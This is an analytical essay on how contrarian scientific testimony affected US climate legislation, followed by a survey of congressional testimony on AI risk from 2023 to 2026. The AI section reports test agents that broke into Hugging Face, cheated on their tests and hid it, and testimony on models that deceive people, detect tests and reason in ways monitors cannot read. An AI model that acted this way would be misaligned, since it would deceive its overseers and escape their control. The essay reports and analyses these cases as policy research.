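*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports an experiment on climate change with 714 American adults. One group read a mock news article in which mainstream scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists then rejected it. On average, this group estimated that 63.5% of climate scientists accepted human-caused warming, against 68.9% in a control group that did not read the article. The difference was larger among people who strongly supported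 free markets. Another group read about studies that had found 97% agreement, then read the article, and gave an average estimate of 86.1%.

Contrarians may not need good credentials to have this effect. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change regardless of the source's expertise, even when a mainstream view was also presented. If that holds for hearings, Crichton, a novelist, could have had as much effect as Lindzen, an MIT professor. In the experiments, the effect disappeared when people then read a statement of where the weight of evidence lay.

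Seating more mainstream scientists may not counter the influence of contrarian witnesses. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people mock television debates about a vaccine for a fictitious disease. Some panels had three defenders of the vaccine and three opponents, and others had five defenders and one opponent. They found no evidence that the five-to-one panels reduced the harm opponents did to people's attitudes toward vaccination, even in an experiment where all the guests spoke. Warning the audience beforehand about false balance helped.

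Their first experiment had only 101 participants, all psychology students, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, Baird's 2010 hearing, where some panels had one contrarian in four witnesses, may have left its audience with nearly as much doubt as an even split would have. A chair could better prevent that by opening with a plain statement of what most specialists think and giving a mainstream witness time to answer the dissenter. In the first vaccine experiment, a direct rebuttal reduced the damage.

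### Whether that impression turns people against a law

People can think scientists disagree and still want Congress to act. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, the balanced article lowered average support for climate policy from 3.55 to 3.50, a difference well within chance. Acceptance of human-caused warming fell from 3.40 to 3.25, which was not statistically significant either. But with about 140 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least about a third of a standard deviation. The drop in perceived consensus was about a quarter of a standard deviation and only just reached significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller resulting effect on policy support.

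Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) had some of their 1,048 participants read a news article that stated the scientific consensus. The statement raised readers' estimates of scientific agreement but did not change their other attitudes to climate change. So persuading people that scientists disagree may not reduce their support for action.

PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, however, describes a reanalysis of two American experiments in which researchers showed people misinformation, such as a fabricated petition against the consensus. The reanalysis supports the idea that doubts about scientific agreement weaken people's own beliefs about the climate. But misinformation can change both at once, so it is hard to show that one caused the other. A fabricated petition is also cruder than testimony from a witness like Christy, who had real data.

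In a second experiment by Cook and colleagues, misinformation that directly attacked the consensus made free-market supporters less willing to accept human-caused warming and people with little enthusiasm for free markets more willing. If members of Congress react in the same way, a contrarian witness could push the parties further apart without changing the average opinion.

These experiments exposed people to an argument once, but Congress heard the same few contrarians for twenty years. In a study of repetition, 172 people, nearly all of whom accepted climate science, found contrarian claims more believable after a single repetition, according to the researchers' summary in Nieman Lab. Repetition also made mainstream claims more believable, so it favors contrarians only if people hear them disproportionately often.

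Applying any of this to legislators is risky because members have staff who can read the assessments, and most have taken a public position before the hearing starts. Koehler suggested that people with strong opinions may find it easier to dismiss an expert they disagree with. But he also suggested that a filmed argument between two experts might have a stronger effect than two written comments, and a hearing is closer to a filmed argument.

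### From the witness table to the press

Wire services carried Hansen's 1988 testimony across the country, which shows that a witness can reach the public. A hearing with a contrarian on the panel also makes a reporter's job easier, because it supplies a respectable quotation from each side. Companies have the most to gain from supplying the opposing quotation when the evidence is lopsided, because the story might otherwise present only one side.

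But the contrarians did not need Congress to get into newspapers. The Global Climate Coalition briefed reporters directly in 1992, and Walker's 1998 plan would have trained new scientists to speak to the media. To find out how much the hearings added to this coverage, researchers would have to compare stories that quoted testimony with stories that got the same people's views elsewhere. The experiments don't make this comparison because their participants read articles or watched debates that the researchers had written.

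Politicians also influence the public. Coan and colleagues cite evidence that signals from party leaders are among the most important influences on public opinion about climate change. A voter who doubted the science in 2010 may have picked up that doubt from a senator without ever hearing of Michaels. A contrarian's argument could still have influenced Congress through public opinion, but only after a politician had chosen to repeat it.

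### What members said on the floor

If contrarian scientists persuaded members, their arguments should turn up in members' speeches. Coan and colleagues collected three decades of House and Senate floor speeches and divided them into about 2.5 million paragraphs, roughly 111,000 of them about climate change. They trained a language model to label contrarian claims. It scored 0.85 on a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, when tested against 2,151 hand-labelled paragraphs. The student labellers agreed only moderately, so an expert settled 510 disputed cases.

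The most common claim by far, making up about a third of the total, was that climate policy costs too much. Claims that the country needs fossil fuels were also common. Members attacked the science much less often, and when they did, they mostly disputed the consensus or blamed natural variation.

Coan and colleagues define "contrarian" broadly. Under their definition, a member who accepts the science but says a carbon tax would hurt poor families makes a contrarian claim, even if it is true. They call their figures at best an upper bound on misinformation.

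Even so, the speeches don't much resemble the scientists' testimony. Lindzen talked about clouds and feedbacks, and Christy about the air above the tropics. Members talked mainly about jobs, prices and American energy, as the economists and industry witnesses had. The clearest link between testimony and a speech is Montgomery's cost estimates, which Hagel quoted in the Senate in 1997. Hagel found the numbers useful, but he already wanted to restrict the treaty, so quoting them doesn't show that they changed his mind.

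*A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identifying Partisan Framing of Climate Change* analyses floor speeches from 1987 to 2017 and finds that Republicans increasingly used the language of denial, especially around the phrase "global warming". This is compatible with the picture above, because an argument can become more common and still make up a small share of what members say. Coan and colleagues also found that members kept questioning the science while adding many more arguments against the proposed solutions.

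Members of Congress are also subject to stronger influences than testimony. In Coan and colleagues' statistical model, a typical Republican's speech on climate change had a 9.5% chance of containing a contrarian claim, against 0.77% for a Democrat's. Among Republicans, a more conservative voting record raised the chance substantially. Campaign money and local jobs in fossil fuels had small effects. For example, two standard deviations more fossil fuel employment raised the Democrats' figure only to 1.24%. The model did not include the hearings a member had attended, so it can't rule out an effect of testimony, but party alone accounts for a great deal.

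### Members who had already decided

A member who opposes a bill has good reason to invite a witness who will justify the opposition. When that happens, the member's belief matches the testimony but came before it. Rohrabacher had dismissed the theory of global warming before he chaired a 1995 hearing on climate models, and at the end he said he was more sceptical than before. He may have been sincere, but because he already leaned that way, he isn't a good example of a member whose mind a witness changed.

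The timing of the speeches fits this explanation better than steady persuasion. Coan and colleagues found that contrarian claims peaked in 1997, 2008–09 and 2015, the years of the Kyoto treaty, the cap-and-trade bills and the Paris climate agreement. If testimony gradually convinced members, contrarian speech should have grown as hearings accumulated, and bills should have mattered less. Instead, members used these arguments most when they had something to oppose. Guber and colleagues likewise link how much members speak about climate change to news and outside events.

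A witness can still matter to a member who has already decided. It is easier to oppose a popular bill by citing an MIT professor than by mentioning a coal company in the district. Such testimony would help a member explain a vote without changing the member's beliefs, and it might keep a few nervous members from defecting. Upton's retreat from his earlier statements in 2010 suggests that some Republicans needed a public reason to oppose action they had once thought necessary. But they could also have cited a think tank or a cost estimate, so it is hard to say how much a witness added.

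### The votes from 1997 to 2022

Votes are a better test of whether doubt about the science mattered. The objections in the table come from the text of the 1997 resolution and, for the other votes, from what speakers stressed at hearings and on the floor around that time. They don't show what each member privately thought.

| Measure | Result | Most prominent objections |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd–Hagel resolution, July 1997 | Passed the Senate 95–0 | Other countries and cost |
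| McCain–Lieberman bill, October 2003 | Failed in the Senate 43–55 | Evidence too thin to rank them |
| McCain–Lieberman proposal, June 2005 | Failed in the Senate 38–60 | Cost, with a substantial minority disputing the science |
| Lieberman–Warner bill, June 2008 | 48–36 to end debate, with 60 needed | Energy prices |
| Waxman–Markey bill, June 2009 | Passed the House 219–212; no Senate vote | Cost, with renewed attacks on the science |
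| Inflation Reduction Act, August 2022 | Passed the Senate 51–50 and became law | Cost and the need for fossil fuels |

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, sponsored the 1997 resolution with Hagel. It said the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Neither condition depended on doubting the science. Members questioned the scientific consensus unusually often in floor speeches that year, but the unanimous vote can't have depended on those doubts, since some of the 95 senators who voted for the resolution later voted for cap-and-trade. The oil industry's cost estimates may have had more influence on the second condition.

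McCain and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, got 43 votes for their cap-and-trade bill in 2003 and 38 for a revised version in 2005. Even without a filibuster, seven senators would have had to switch sides to pass the first and twelve to pass the second. Support fell while the scientific evidence was getting stronger, but not necessarily because senators had become more sceptical. Republicans had gained four seats in the 2004 election, and the revised version included subsidies for nuclear power, which some environmentalists opposed.

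Science was more prominent in the 2005 Senate vote than in the others for which there is good evidence. Fisher and colleagues counted statements at hearings in 2005–06 and found that nearly a quarter of those about whether humans cause climate change disputed it, but there was far more disagreement with the idea that regulation would not hurt the economy. Their count starts in 2005, so it can't show what mattered in 2003. Coan and colleagues found relatively few contrarian claims on the floor between 1995 and 2005, apart from the jump in 1997.

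In June 2008 the Senate fell twelve votes short of ending debate on the Lieberman–Warner bill, another cap-and-trade plan, and sixteen senators did not vote. Expensive gasoline had given the bill's opponents an easy argument. Speeches about the benefits and necessity of fossil fuels peaked that year, and Republicans at their national convention chanted for more drilling. A witness who disputed the tree-ring record would have added little to the case against the bill.

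The case that contrarian science had an effect is strongest for the Waxman–Markey bill. By 2009, contrarian claims appeared in about 15% of floor speeches that mentioned climate change. Most of these claims concerned solutions, but Coan and colleagues also found distinct jumps in claims that the climate was not changing, that humans were not responsible and that scientists were alarmist. Broun called human-caused climate change a hoax during the House debate on the bill. Yet House committees had heard Christy and Michaels that February, and the House still passed the bill in June, so any votes their testimony lost were too few to defeat it there.

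Congress passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, without settling the argument over climate change. No Republican voted for it, and the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. Democrats used a budget procedure that prevents a filibuster, so they needed only a simple majority. They also chose to subsidise clean energy through tax credits, whereas Waxman–Markey would have capped emissions and raised the price of fossil fuels. Members were still raising objections, and Coan and colleagues estimate that floor speeches from 2021 onwards were about five times as likely to challenge climate solutions as speeches in the mid-2000s.

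So contrarian arguments did not prevent a law once one party had enough votes and a bill its own coal-state members could accept. The comparison isn't perfect, since solar and wind power were much cheaper by 2022, and subsidies are easier to vote for than a cap. Contrarian testimony might also help explain why Democrats had to pass the law alone, but Republicans could vote no without denying the science. *Climate Deniers of the 119th Congress and the Second Trump Administration*, a report from the liberal Center for American Progress, counted 119 members who denied the consensus in the Congress elected in 2024, down from 123. Even if all 119 were Republicans, they would be fewer than half of the party's members in Congress, though some of the others may have kept their doubts to themselves.

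Objections about other countries have lasted as well as any about science. The Center for American Progress quotes Rodney Davis, an Illinois Republican, complaining in 2020 that world leaders were letting China pollute more than the United States, the European Union and others combined. Byrd and Hagel made much the same point in 1997.

### What lobbying did to Waxman–Markey's chances

In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated the effect of lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all lobbying spending in 2009–10. Some wanted it to pass, so the economists first had to work out which companies stood to gain or lose.

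They did this without relying on what companies said about themselves. Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that people could bet at the time on whether the bill would become law, and the price of a bet showed how likely investors thought it was to pass. If a company's shares tended to fall when the bill's chances rose, investors expected the bill to hurt it. In related work, Meng estimated that the bill would have reduced the combined value of all listed American companies by $150 billion, or roughly 1%.

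Meng and Rode then matched these expected gains and losses to lobbying records and found that companies with more to gain or lose spent more. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart among the expected losers, and General Electric as a big spender that expected to gain. Meng and Rode put their results into a contest model of lobbying, in which each company spends money to raise or lower a bill's chance of passing. The model implied that lobbying by the expected losers was more effective than lobbying by the expected winners.

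The economists estimated that lobbying cut the Waxman–Markey bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, a drop of nearly a quarter, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, the energy institute where Rode worked. They multiplied the 13-point drop by the $467 billion in climate damage that they expected the law to prevent, which gave a cost of about $60 billion.

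The 55% depends on the contest model, because nobody could observe what would have happened to Waxman–Markey without lobbying. EPIC reports that the winners outspent the losers, while Gabbatiss describes the sums as comparable. Either way, the losers' lobbying had more effect per dollar. Meng and Rode could not establish why, but suggested that the losers might have organised better, gathered better information or lobbied on related issues at the same time.

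Thirteen points is a large effect for a bill with roughly even odds, but the bill could easily have failed without any lobbying. Meng lists other common explanations, including Obama's decision to put health care first and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost Democrats their filibuster-proof majority. The estimate also doesn't directly measure the influence of witnesses. It is not an upper limit on that influence either, because it is a net figure. If the winners' lobbying raised the bill's chances at all, the losers' lobbying must have lowered them by more than 13 points.

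### Why lobbying and contrarian witnesses rise together

Nanko and Coan found that contrarian witnesses were more common at hearings where fossil fuel companies spent more on lobbying and campaigns, and Meng and Rode estimate that lobbying hurt the bill's chances. Even together, these findings don't show that the witnesses helped to defeat it.

Suppose Congress considers ten climate bills, five of which would cost oil and coal companies a lot of money. The companies lobby hard against those five, and members from coal states invite contrarian witnesses to the hearings on them. Four of the five expensive bills fail because of their cost, but only one of the other five fails. Bills with contrarian witnesses then fail four times as often as the rest, even though the witnesses changed no votes.

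A researcher could try to solve this by comparing expensive bills that attracted contrarian witnesses with expensive bills that didn't, which requires that some serious bills attracted none. Only a handful of national cap-and-trade bills reached a vote, so there are few cases to compare. Nanko and Coan also set out to explain which witnesses gained access to hearings, not how members voted afterwards.

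Better evidence would come from comparing members who heard different testimony for reasons unrelated to their opinions. For example, a witness might fall ill, or a scheduling conflict might keep some members away. If members who heard the contrarian later changed their speeches or votes more than similar colleagues who missed him, the testimony probably had an effect. Private letters and staff memos could also show whether an office doubted the science before it chose a witness. Knowing that a company suggested the witness would reveal the company's intentions, but not whether the testimony changed minds or votes.

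### How well each link holds

The evidence is weaker for links closer to legislation. The table shows a grade for the evidence on each link and what could change that grade.

| Link | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing paired experts makes people think scientists agree less | Well supported, though the effect is usually small | Large experiments with footage of real hearings |
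| Thinking scientists disagree lowers support for climate laws | Mixed; any effect of one exposure is probably small | Experiments big enough to detect small effects, with repeated exposure |
| Testimony spread doubt through the press | Plausible, but hard to separate from contrarians' other access to reporters | A comparison of coverage from hearings and from elsewhere |
| Contrarian scientists changed members' beliefs | Weak; many members' views came first | Private records, or members' positions before and after testimony |
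| Members' doubts about the science decided votes | Unlikely in 1997 and weak for 2005 and 2008; possible for some members in 2009 | Evidence that members who cited cost would have voted yes if they had trusted the science |
| Contrarian witnesses delayed a climate law | Unproven; a small contribution is possible | Evidence that testimony moved or held votes that a bill needed |

The contrarians probably had their best chance to influence Congress in the early 1990s, when the gap between the parties on environmental votes was less than half as wide as it was by 2010 and more members might have been open to persuasion. Their influence in that period is also the hardest to test, because the Senate did not vote on a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions until 2003.

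## Who has testified to Congress on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI witnesses like the ones for climate hearings. Very few witnesses at the events below were dismissive, meaning they told a committee that the risk is negligible or too speculative to legislate on. The kind of panel seen in climate hearings, where dismissive witnesses face researchers who warn of catastrophe, therefore doesn't seem to have formed yet. Two people from the same think tank came closest to being dismissive, and both still wanted something done about the risk.

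This selection of events leaves out some prominent hearings, including the Senate Judiciary Committee's from 2023, so it shows what kinds of panel Congress has held but not how common each kind is.

### A closed Senate forum on doomsday scenarios, December 2023

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, organised nine private meetings on AI. The one on 6 December was called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Hodan Omaar, a senior policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, submitted a written statement for it.

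Omaar (2023) objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used for a system that learns without supervision and can transform the world. She accepted that such a system could hypothetically destroy humanity by acting against its makers' intentions, helping terrorists design a pathogen, or upsetting nuclear deterrence by revealing how a rival could retaliate. But she thought religious language polarised the issue and implied that scientists would cause an apocalypse unless someone stopped them.

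Omaar compared the fear of AI with some people's earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the earth. The collider created no such black hole, and in 2012 it helped physicists find the Higgs boson. Omaar said it would have been misguided to stop the research because of a disaster that might never happen.

The analogy is weaker than it looks because physicists had independent grounds for confidence. Cosmic rays have struck the earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. There is no similar natural evidence about machines more capable than people.

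Besides drawing the analogy, Omaar told senators that some experts warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, while others dismissed the danger. Policymakers couldn't know which group was right, she said, so they would have to "contend with the potential risks of AGI".

She then considered a proposal for an international panel on AI safety modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Critics had warned that AI safety research was too new, so the panel might find only "a brittle consensus in a thin research environment". Omaar preferred an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, take whistleblower reports and prepare a response in case anyone built it. This would help only if the response could still work once AGI existed.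 Still, someone who thought the risk negligible would be unlikely to propose such an institute.

The forum may well have included a true pairing, given its subject and the disagreement Omaar described. This is hard to check because neither the public nor the press could attend. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of the nine meetings. They say an independent account by the website Tech Policy Press gave some insight into who was over-represented.

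Merve Hickok had testified publicly to the House Oversight Committee that March. She said the country lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise to manage rapid change. The part of her testimony that she quotes is about the government being unprepared for AI in general, not about catastrophe.

### The House China committee, 25 June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard three witnesses in June 2025, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). They were Thomas Mahnken, president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments; Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network; and Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the AI company Anthropic.

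Before any witness spoke, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, raised the risk of losing control of AI. He played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines, and said it was a wake-up call for Congress. He was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He also said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until "we know it is safe".

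In his opening statement, Mahnken treated AI as a long competition with China. He thought the United States could lose by either carelessly letting China take its data and inventions or letting fear slow it down until China overtook it. He also said the government should regulate new technology where necessary, and he did not tell members that catastrophic risk was negligible.

Beall argued that the country was in two races. The first was an ordinary contest with China for commercial, military and political advantage. The second, which he called "humanity against time", was the race towards superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He told members that Nobel and Turing Award winners feared people might lose control of very advanced systems. He said such systems could destroy electric grids or develop incurable viruses if they were in the wrong hands and had no guardrails.

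He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and for use as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted narrow talks with China on reducing the danger, provided each side could verify the other's actions. In the same statement he called for "deregulation and acceleration", faster military adoption of AI and stronger controls on technology that China could use. A witness who warns of catastrophe may still want fewer rules for most of the industry.

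A witness can also oppose regulation without dismissing the risk. Kinsey Fabrizio asked in September 2025 for a pause in enforcing state AI laws, but that request doesn't show what she thought about catastrophic risk.

In December 2025 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biosecurity. Its chair, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, praised what AI could do for medicine but said the government had to keep checking whether its safeguards were adequate. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025), Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, said the hearing had covered "all sorts of scary things" and asked a witness about the good uses. It is reasonable for a member to ask about benefits as well as risks, and doing so doesn't require a dismissive witness.

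### The House Oversight roundtable, April 2026

A House Oversight subcommittee came closer to a pairing in April 2026, at a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Anthropic had recently announced that it would limit its Mythos model to selected customers because the model could apparently get past cybersecurity defences. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether any panelist believed the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

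Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder, doubted that AI would cause human extinction, telling members, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But according to the Associated Press, he also said the federal government should seriously fund AI safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models worked.

Beall also attended the roundtable. The Associated Press reports that he warned of the country losing its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security. The roundtable would have been a fairly clear pairing if he had repeated his 2025 testimony about superintelligence. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, said constituents expected Congress, not companies, to protect them.

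The most alarming remarks came from members. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, did not trust Congress to pass sensible safeguards and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress did not start thinking seriously about the problems AI creates. Other members asked about issues besides extinction, including chatbots handling government data, sexual images of real people and the energy AI uses.

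### The Senate hearing on rogue agents, 30 September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 September a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on such attacks, with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, in the chair. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) and the witnesses' own accounts give the panel. The reporter Yuqing Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes most of what they said:

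- Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, said that models were already deceiving people while pursuing other goals. He thought AI was improving faster than the tools for controlling it, and called the recent incidents "our warning shots".
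- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked Congress to consider strict liability, which does not depend on proving fault, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, said that AI made attacks faster and easier but wasn't necessarily inventing new ones. In one attack on a Mexican water utility, an AI system rapidly tried thousands of passwords and failed because the utility had changed its default ones.
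- Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and used to make forecasts for OpenAI, warned that companies were about to automate AI research itself.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was happening. He expected that a system with the wrong goals would become harder to notice, because AIs increasingly know when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is getting harder to follow, and they are getting better at hacking and could cover their tracks.

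Hobbhahn supported part of this. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and he said they had no reliable way to monitor such reasoning.

Kokotajlo recommended that the government require far more openness from AI companies and redirect computing power away from automating AI research. He said that, by recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic spent around half of their computing power on AI research and development. Cutting that share to, say, 10% would, he said, slow the race and free computing power for safety research and useful products.

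His 50% forecast was a personal guess, and he told senators so. A well-informed sceptic might have asked what evidence would change his mind, or how much a cut in computing power would slow research. Liu does not report that any other witness challenged the forecast. The panel had no false balance, but senators may have missed a useful argument.

The objections came from senators, who could make them without denying that AI might be dangerous. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing down could disadvantage the country. Gallego doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked.

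Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wants to make companies pay for the damage their agents cause, and that he complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world" from executives who then avoid responsibility. A senator can be doubtful or undecided about extinction and still propose a strict law.

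Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not attend. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation. House Democrats had been trying since August to get AI company heads to testify under oath, which depended on the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*.

Other researchers were due to speak to senators in private. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for a bipartisan meeting on 16 September with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. None of the announced speakers was a known sceptic. The organiser of a private briefing can choose speakers from only one side, and the briefing leaves no testimony to check.

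### Chips and cyberattacks, October to December 2026

After September, Congress's best-known AI witness was Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On 1 December he answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed session before leaders of the House Foreign Affairs and China committees. Two days later he appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) describes a House session about chip exports, China and Huang's dealings with the White House.

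After the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, said that Huang's actions showed why Congress had to pass laws. But a witness whom members question about smuggled chips is not there to dispute the risk of losing control of AI, and it would be a mistake to count him as dismissive because he sells chips.

The House Homeland Security Committee scheduled a subcommittee hearing for 10 December on the country's readiness for a major AI incident. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists these witnesses:

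- Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos
- Stacy O'Mara, chief policy officer of Armadin
- Tatyana Bolton, executive director of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition
- Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the AI Now Institute

Most of the witnesses work on protecting networks, and none are from METR, Apollo or the AI Futures Project. A panel like this might discuss a very serious attack without mentioning superintelligence.

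Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will choose most of the witnesses from January. Concern about AI was bipartisan, however. Also in November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by two Democrats and a Republican (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Sorting the witnesses

The table sorts testimony by what each witness said at that event, as shown by a transcript, the witness's own statement or a news report. Witnesses count as risk-warning if they said that AI could escape human control or kill on a vast scale. They count as focused on present harms if they discussed damage AI is already doing, or who should pay for it, without also discussing catastrophe. The dismissive column is deliberately broad and includes anyone who played down the danger, even if they also asked for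 action.

| Event | Risk-warning | Dismissive (loosely) | Present harms | Silent on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate forum, December 2023 | — | Omaar | — | — |
| House China committee, June 2025 | Beall | — | — | Mahnken |
| House Oversight roundtable, April 2026 | — | Atkinson | — | Beall, Overton |
| Senate hearing on rogue agents, September 2026 | Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo | — | Painter, Ohm, Gaudette | — |

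No row has names in both of the first two columns. Under the stricter definition, a dismissive witness must call the risk negligible or too speculative to legislate on. That column would then probably be empty, though Atkinson's one-line answer could be read either way. The April roundtable comes closest to a pairing on the public record, because Atkinson appeared there with a man who had warned another committee about superintelligence ten months earlier.

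Some entries are uncertain. News reports quote only a few remarks, so Beall may have mentioned loss of control in April without a reporter writing it down. The forum's row has one name because the meeting was private, and a full record might put people in several columns. Painter could also count as risk-warning, since the agents he described hid what they were doing from the people in charge. But in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he says his aim is to give policymakers factual information about what people have observed.

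### Who pays the AI witnesses

Clark has the clearest financial interest in how Congress regulates advanced AI, because he co-founded a company that builds it. Huang's company sells the chips, and Fabrizio's association represents technology businesses. Gaudette and Lee work for a company that sells cybersecurity, so utilities that took Gaudette's warnings seriously might buy more from it. All are industry-funded, but they have quite different reasons to want or fear regulation.

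People paid by AI companies do not always dismiss AI risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Hawley suspects that such warnings are self-interested. He objected that executives who warned of an existential threat also supported an antitrust exemption and a role for themselves in writing the rules. If he is right, a company could profit from warning about the risk as well as from denying it.

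Both of the loosely dismissive witnesses came from ITIF, so its donors matter a lot. Omaar's statement does not name them. On the other side, the public witness page for the September hearing gives the titles and employers of Painter and Hobbhahn but not who funds their organisations. METR asks for donations on its website. Kokotajlo told senators that he led a small research nonprofit but did not say who supported it. A donor who fears catastrophe is likely to choose researchers who share that fear, so members have the same reason to ask about philanthropic grants as about corporate ones. The House disclosure rule does not cover either kind of grant if the money is private and American.

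A company can also influence a witness by controlling access. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission, and Kokotajlo complained that it could examine only one of several incidents and had six days on site. An evaluator that will need access again has some reason to be tactful, even if the company pays it nothing.

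## What the climate record predicts for panels on AI risk

Congress has heard very few witnesses who dismiss AI risk, so if AI hearings follow the climate pattern, most of that pattern is still to come. People who worry about AI have expected something like it since at least 2018. The comparison with climate is good for how committees choose witnesses but much weaker for what experts believe.

### Two lessons that people draw from climate politics

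In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a 2018 paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum thought that AI companies with profits from very advanced AI to protect might promote doubt, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had. He called scepticism politicised when people voice it for any purpose other than understanding the subject better.

"Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", a 2018 paper by Seth Baum, argues that an industry campaign to cast doubt on AI risk could work even better than the one on climate, though Baum did not think such a campaign had begun. The sceptics of 2018 ran no advertising campaigns, and most of them argued politely in journals. But many of the people who understand AI best also build it, as if the main experts on warming were oil geologists. Computer scientists had often doubted superintelligence because earlier excitement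 about AI had ended in disappointment and funding cuts, so a company could find sincere sceptics without paying anyone. The risk is also harder to demonstrate than the greenhouse effect, which can be shown in a laboratory, because superintelligent machines do not exist yet and cannot be tested. Some AI companies also run the platforms where people get their news.

Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right. He wanted researchers to build as much agreement as they honestly could and to publicise it. He also advised sincere sceptics to decline speaking invitations where others would use their remarks as a political tool, which could easily include invitations to congressional hearings.

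Jeffrey Heninger's *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, puts more of the blame on alliances. Republicans once backed environmental treaties. The Senate ratified the Montreal Protocol unanimously under Reagan, and in 1992 it approved the UN climate convention without a recorded vote. In Heninger's account, the first partisan alliance on climate formed at congressional hearings in the 1980s. Al Gore, then a House Democrat, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research, and scientists and environmentalists came to rely on him and other Democrats without seriously looking for a rising Republican as well. Fossil fuel companies, contrarian scientists and conservative think tanks formed a rival alliance from about 1990. Democrats then helped this rival alliance with measures like the 1993 energy tax, which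 exempted solar and wind power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, though neither burns fossil fuel.

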